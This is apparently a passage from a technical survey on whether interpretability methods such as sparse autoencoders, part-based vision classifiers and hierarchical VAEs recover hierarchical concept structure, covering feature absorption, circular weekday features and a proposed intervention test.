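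The sub-parts improved the fit to bird anatomy. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the finest parts with points that people had marked on birds, such as the beak and the tail, using a measure of shared information that reaches 100 for a perfect match. The score was 68.6 with the hierarchy and 60.4 for the same number of parts without it, so the gain did not come only from having more parts.

### Levels of scale in hierarchical variational autoencoders

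A network can have a hierarchy of hidden variables without having one of parts. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into hidden variables and learns to rebuild the image from them. A hierarchical version arranges the variables in levels **z**₁ to **z**_L and makes each level depend on those before it:

$$p(\mathbf x,\mathbf z_1,\dots,\mathbf z_L)=p(\mathbf x\mid\mathbf z_1,\dots,\mathbf z_L)\;p(\mathbf z_1)\prod_{l=2}^{L}p(\mathbf z_l\mid\mathbf z_1,\dots,\mathbf z_{l-1})$$

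In Rewon Child's very deep model from 2020, the levels are grids of increasing resolution. The coarse grids largely determine a picture's layout, and the fine grids add local detail.

These levels follow spatial scale. In a picture of an owl, a coarse grid might determine the owl's outline and a fine one the texture of its feathers. The wing has no level of its own, because its shape depends on the coarse grid and its texture on the fine one. The grids are also arranged the same way for every image, so their arrangement cannot show that one picture contains an owl with two wings and another contains two cars.

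### Whether part structure makes the models easier to interpret

An explanation such as "this is a swallow because of its head" helps only if the model's evidence comes from the head. In a vision transformer it often does not, because attention mixes information between patches.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested this on six existing classifiers that explain their decisions through image regions. They removed everything outside a region before the network processed that region. On photographs of 200 bird species, this lowered the accuracy of one classifier, PDiscoFormer, from 88.8% to 55.9%. Retraining PDiscoFormer under the same restriction raised its accuracy to 85.1%, but other classifiers recovered much less.

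IsoPartFormer always encodes its coarse parts in isolation. Its score for class c is a sum of one term for each part k and one for each pair of parts u and v:

$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{(u,v)}z_c^{(uv)}$$

The score is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on the pixels of its own part or pair. To test the explanations, Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 photographs and compared the effect on the decision with the contribution the model had assigned to each part. The rank correlation was 0.94, while the other classifiers reached at most 0.34. The design partly ensures a high correlation, because the terms depend on separate regions. The result still shows that the explanations match what the model uses, and the accuracy of 91.9% shows that this need not make classification worse.

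The hierarchy of parts was not what made the explanations accurate. Tomczyk and colleagues added the components one at a time, before fine-tuning the network:

| Version | Accuracy | Correlation between claimed and actual effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat parts, full attention | 89.9% | 0.53 |
| Flat parts, each in isolation | 89.2% | 0.85 |
| Coarse parts refined through sub-parts, in isolation | 89.2% | 0.85 |

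All of the improvement in the correlation comes from isolation. The final explanation also has no tree, because it lists only the six coarse parts and their pairs.

In a pilot study, Tomczyk and colleagues showed explanations from four methods to 33 people and asked them to choose the true species from four candidates and to predict the model's answer:

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Predicted the model's answer |
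|---|---:|---:|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT, based on typical parts | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM, a heat map of important regions | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

IsoPartFormer did best on both tasks, but Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between it and PDiscoFormer. Each of the four methods explained a different model, and none was a version of IsoPartFormer without sub-parts, so the study cannot show whether the hierarchy helped people understand the decisions.

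## Arguments over whether interpretability should recover hierarchy

Advocates of hierarchy in interpretability tools expect it to make latents easier to find, make general latents more reliable detectors, and let users steer a whole family of concepts at once. So far, researchers have directly tested only the claim about detector reliability.

### Searching, detecting and steering

Grandien and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both argue that a flat list of thousands of latents is hard to navigate. The graph that Grandien and colleagues built from an ordinary SAE for CLIP had about 225 parents with an average of 13 children each, so a user could read 225 labels and then about 13 more, instead of about 6,100. But the graph left out almost two-thirds of the latents, and a user who needed one of those would still have to search the flat list. A text search would find a latent labelled "owl"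 quickly, so a hierarchy should help most when users don't know what to look for. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people how related the linked latents were, but nobody appears to have measured whether people find latents faster with a hierarchy.

The argument about detectors has better support. Someone who uses a bird latent to find photographs of birds will miss the owls, without any warning, if an owl latent has absorbed them. Nested dictionaries greatly reduced such gaps on the first-letter test. But a linear probe detected the words that the general latents missed, so a user who already knows which concept to detect can train a probe instead. SAEs are most useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label, and without labels it is hard to check for gaps.

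Steering means changing a model's representation to change its behaviour. Suppose a user wants a model to stop writing about birds. If the SAE has separate bird and owl latents, setting the bird latent to zero removes the bird direction from the representation of every bird. If the owl latent has absorbed the bird direction, the same edit leaves owls unaffected. With a link from bird to owl, the user would know to change both latents. Grandien and colleagues argue that a hierarchy would make such edits consistent and automatic, but their main experiments do not include steering. A user could also avoid the problem by subtracting a bird direction found with a probe, which acts on all birds without any links.

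A hierarchy that is good for one purpose may be bad for another. For browsing, Grandien and colleagues consider it most important that children are more specific than their parents, but for steering with a hierarchy whose meaning is already clear, they give more weight to whether parents and children fire together.

### Structure that the network may not use

One objection is that a hierarchy in the representation may play no part in the network's computation. Word co-occurrence alone can place related concepts close together, whether or not later layers use this arrangement.

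A language model can represent related concepts in a geometric pattern without using that pattern to answer questions about them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models' vectors for the seven days of the week form a circle in calendar order. They then asked the models 49 questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29.

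To test whether the two better models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a map from each model's representation of the day to a point on a circle. They moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a question about the other day.

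The models therefore get the starting day from the plane of the circle, but they may not count by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts as a circle but did not use the circle for the computation. Both results could hold if a model gets the day from the circle and then adds by some other method.

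Successful steering does not settle the question either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a vector that can control a model from a variable the model itself uses. A steering vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model does not normally take. The evidence would be stronger if the vector worked on new kinds of input, had a specific effect, and combined predictably with the rest of the computation.

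This objection matters most for steering a network and explaining its behaviour. A hierarchy that the network does not use could still help a person search a list of latents.

### Concepts that form circles

Circular features are another reason to question whether a tree is the right shape. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that are either independent, as latitude and longitude might be for places, or never present together, as with dog breeds. A circle cannot be split in either way, because each coordinate limits the other and both are usually present.

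"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" describes a search for multidimensional features that can't be split into simpler ones. The method groups SAE latents with similar dictionary vectors, rebuilds the representations from one group at a time, and scores how hard the result is to split. Among 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The search found few other features with a clear meaning, and the paper leaves open whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

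A tree can record that Monday and Thursday are both days, but not that Monday is next to Tuesday. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart. A clustering method that always divides items into branches has to separate some neighbouring days. It might put Sunday and Monday on different main branches, although they are as close as any other neighbours.

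The circular arrangement of weekday vectors does not rule out a taxonomy in which all seven days are children of "day". Gupta and colleagues provide some support for treating the days as separate categories. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the vector towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44–60° apart, and that irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it by similar amounts to clock times.

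Gupta and colleagues then edited the vector for the day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The space between days therefore does not seem to represent the time of day. However, days are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

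### Methods that return the geometry they assume

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged and misses those that do not fit it. In the simplest design, a latent fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so it fires for every point on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along a line at positions 1, 2 and 3. A latent that fires above 1.5 responds to the second and third, and one that fires below 2.5 responds to the first and second, so no single latent can pick out the middle one.

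They tested this on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. The best latents in two standard designs had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but scored below about 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, that avoids this problem by comparing the input with a set of learned points:

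$$\mathbf z=\operatorname{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf w_i\rVert^2\big)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is the point for latent i, and λ sets how quickly a latent's score falls with distance. Sparsemax turns the scores into activations that sum to 1, many of them exactly 0. With learned points at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an input at 2 gives the activations (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept has its own latent. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

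SAEs with a fixed number of active latents could suit one level of a hierarchy better than another. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, they explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when they had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. A general concept with varied children may need more dimensions than a specific one, and therefore more active latents.

This is a serious objection to treating a hierarchical SAE's output as evidence of hierarchy, but it also applies to flat SAEs. A flat dictionary without a bird latent does not show that the model lacks the concept. The experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts, so they do not show how an SAE's assumptions affect parent and child concepts such as bird and owl.

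An SAE's assumptions also determine how circles appear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. A direction-based method represents a curved shape with a group of latents whose combinations contain it, while a point-based method represents the shape with points along it. In an ordinary SAE, the circle of days of the week could therefore appear as several related latents. A method that searches only for parent-child relations might misclassify these as a small hierarchy.

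### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a model's concepts had one correct division into units, SAEs of different sizes might be expected to converge on it. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, which had between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar dictionary vector in the smaller one.
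2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2, treat the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, swap the latent, along with any others that match the same part of the smaller dictionary, for the latents it resembles.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". Adding such novel latents to smaller SAEs improved reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs had missed information.

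Leask and colleagues also trained a meta-SAE, which breaks down an SAE's dictionary vectors instead of a model's representations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 vectors. The vector for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. Sport is a broader category that includes rugby, but Ireland is not, so these components are not levels of a taxonomy.

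To check the decompositions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors.

These results are good evidence against a single correct list of units, but weaker evidence against a hierarchy, because a novel latent can still be the child of an existing one. Suppose a small SAE represents every bird by the vector **p**, which has length 1, and an owl is **p** + **c**, where **c** is perpendicular to **p** and has length 1.2. The cosine similarity between owl and bird is 0.64, so the owl latent counts as novel. Adding it reduces the squared error on an owl from 1.2² = 1.44 to 1, and the remaining error comes from counting **p** twice. In this example, adding a child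 helps whenever its similarity to the parent is below 0.71, which is close to the threshold that Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data.

Leask and colleagues advise users to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

### Human categories and the model's own

A model may also group things differently from people. CLIP's "pool" group, for example, includes both swimming pools and billiard tables. The group may correctly describe how CLIP represents these images, but anyone who graded it against WordNet would count it as an error of the SAE.

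Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that interpretability tools should follow the model's own levels of detail. They draw on renormalisation, a method from physics that replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts its large-scale behaviour. In their terms, a trained network can distinguish only so much detail, and an SAE's dictionary size limits how much detail a researcher can see. They want the tool's limit to respect the network's, because a dictionary that is too large could divide a concept more finely than the network does. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how to measure level of detail in a network.

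Following the model's own categories makes the results harder for people to check, because an unfamiliar group may be either a discovery or noise. One test is whether the group predicts the model's behaviour. For example, if CLIP has a general "pool" concept, moving an image's vector in that concept's direction should improve its match with captions about both swimming pools and billiards.

### Three policies

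Designers of hierarchical SAEs, such as Luo et al., Muchane et al., and Cao et al., impose a hierarchy during training. Luo et al. got more consistent links this way than by connecting separately trained SAEs afterwards. In Shen et al.'s comparison, however, a smaller share of links was meaningful in the forest HSAE than in an ordinary SAE with links added after training.

Wittenmayer and colleagues instead train the SAE first and look for a hierarchy afterwards. This method adapts to whatever the SAE has learned, but it cannot link an owl to a bird latent that no longer fires on owls because of absorption. Engels and colleagues also looked for structure afterwards and showed that it can be useful for editing a model. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they changed the day of the week using the plane they had found from SAE latents. The edit favoured the new answer over the old one by 2.01 logits,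 the model's raw scores for tokens, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the task. When they applied the same planes to layer 6, the SAE plane still worked but the fitted one did not. This is evidence for recovering structure afterwards, though the structure was a circle and not a tree.

Grandien and colleagues leave the choice between these two policies open and suggest combining them by fixing the top levels before training and discovering the lower ones afterwards. This could protect general concepts from absorption, but someone would have to choose those concepts.

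A third policy is to fit several shapes and select the one that best explains the data, as Kemp and Tenenbaum did for animals, colours and cities. Hindupur and colleagues support a related approach, designing each SAE for the geometry of its data, but this requires knowing the geometry beforehand. The scores that Engels and colleagues used are a step towards a test because they measure whether a feature splits into simpler parts, but they do not compare circles with trees. A fuller comparison would apply a method like Kemp and Tenenbaum's to groups of latents, and could select a tree for animals and a ring for days. This would take more work than the other policies, but it would test other shapes on equal terms with the tree.

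### An intervention to test whether a model uses a hierarchy

If a model uses the link from owl to bird, changing the bird direction should affect every kind of bird and leave unrelated concepts alone. A researcher could estimate the direction from sparrows, eagles and robins and test it on owls, so that it cannot contain facts specific to owls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates two languages, gives a formula for removing a direction from a representation:

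$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\big((\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu)\cdot\mathbf d\big)\,\mathbf d$$

Here **h** is the representation, **μ** is an average representation and **d** is the direction, with length 1. The edit sets the bird component to its average value and keeps everything at a right angle to it. The model's answers should then distinguish three possibilities:

| Question after the edit | Model uses a shared bird component | Model stores facts separately for each bird | Edit damages the representation |
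|---|---|---|---|
| Does an owl have feathers? | Answer changes | No change | Answer changes |
| Does an owl hunt at night? | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| Does a trout have gills? | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| Does a car have wheels? | No change | No change | Answer changes |

The reverse edit should have a narrower effect. Removing what distinguishes owls from other birds should change the answer about whether owls hunt at night, but not the answer about whether they have feathers, and it should not affect answers about sparrows. If owls and sparrows were similar but had no shared parent concept, editing either one might affect the other to the same extent.

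The test also needs random directions as a control. *Steering the Language Axis* scales random vectors to the same size as the real edit, which shows how much change any disturbance of that size would cause. Another control would subtract what all birds share, then remove a direction fitted to an arbitrary group, such as birds whose names begin with "s".

The edit should be in an early or middle layer, because an edit near the output can raise or lower the scores of bird words almost directly, without showing how the model uses the concept. Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the circle of days changed the output smoothly when they edited a layer near the output, but in steps when they edited layer 2. Engels and colleagues averaged the rest of the representation, but this experiment has to leave it in place, because averaging it would erase the difference between an owl and a sparrow.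 The model might then recover the bird information from elsewhere, so a negative result would not prove that it has no hierarchy.

No study appears to have run this whole test on an ordinarily trained model. Guo and colleagues edited concepts in a model they had taught the taxonomy. Sakata and colleagues used ordinary models but scored each edit only on the level they had changed. Park and colleagues measured effects one level down, but only at the output layer.

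*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) runs the kind of check the test needs, but on unrelated concepts. It studies a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The experimenters promoted the sub-networks associated with each concept and measured the effect on the words for every concept. Steering the two most steerable concepts mainly raised their own words, while steering weaker ones also raised the words for other concepts. The same measurements for birds, owls and sparrows would show whether steering "bird" raises the words for both owls and sparrows, and whether steering "owl" leaves the words for sparrows unchanged.
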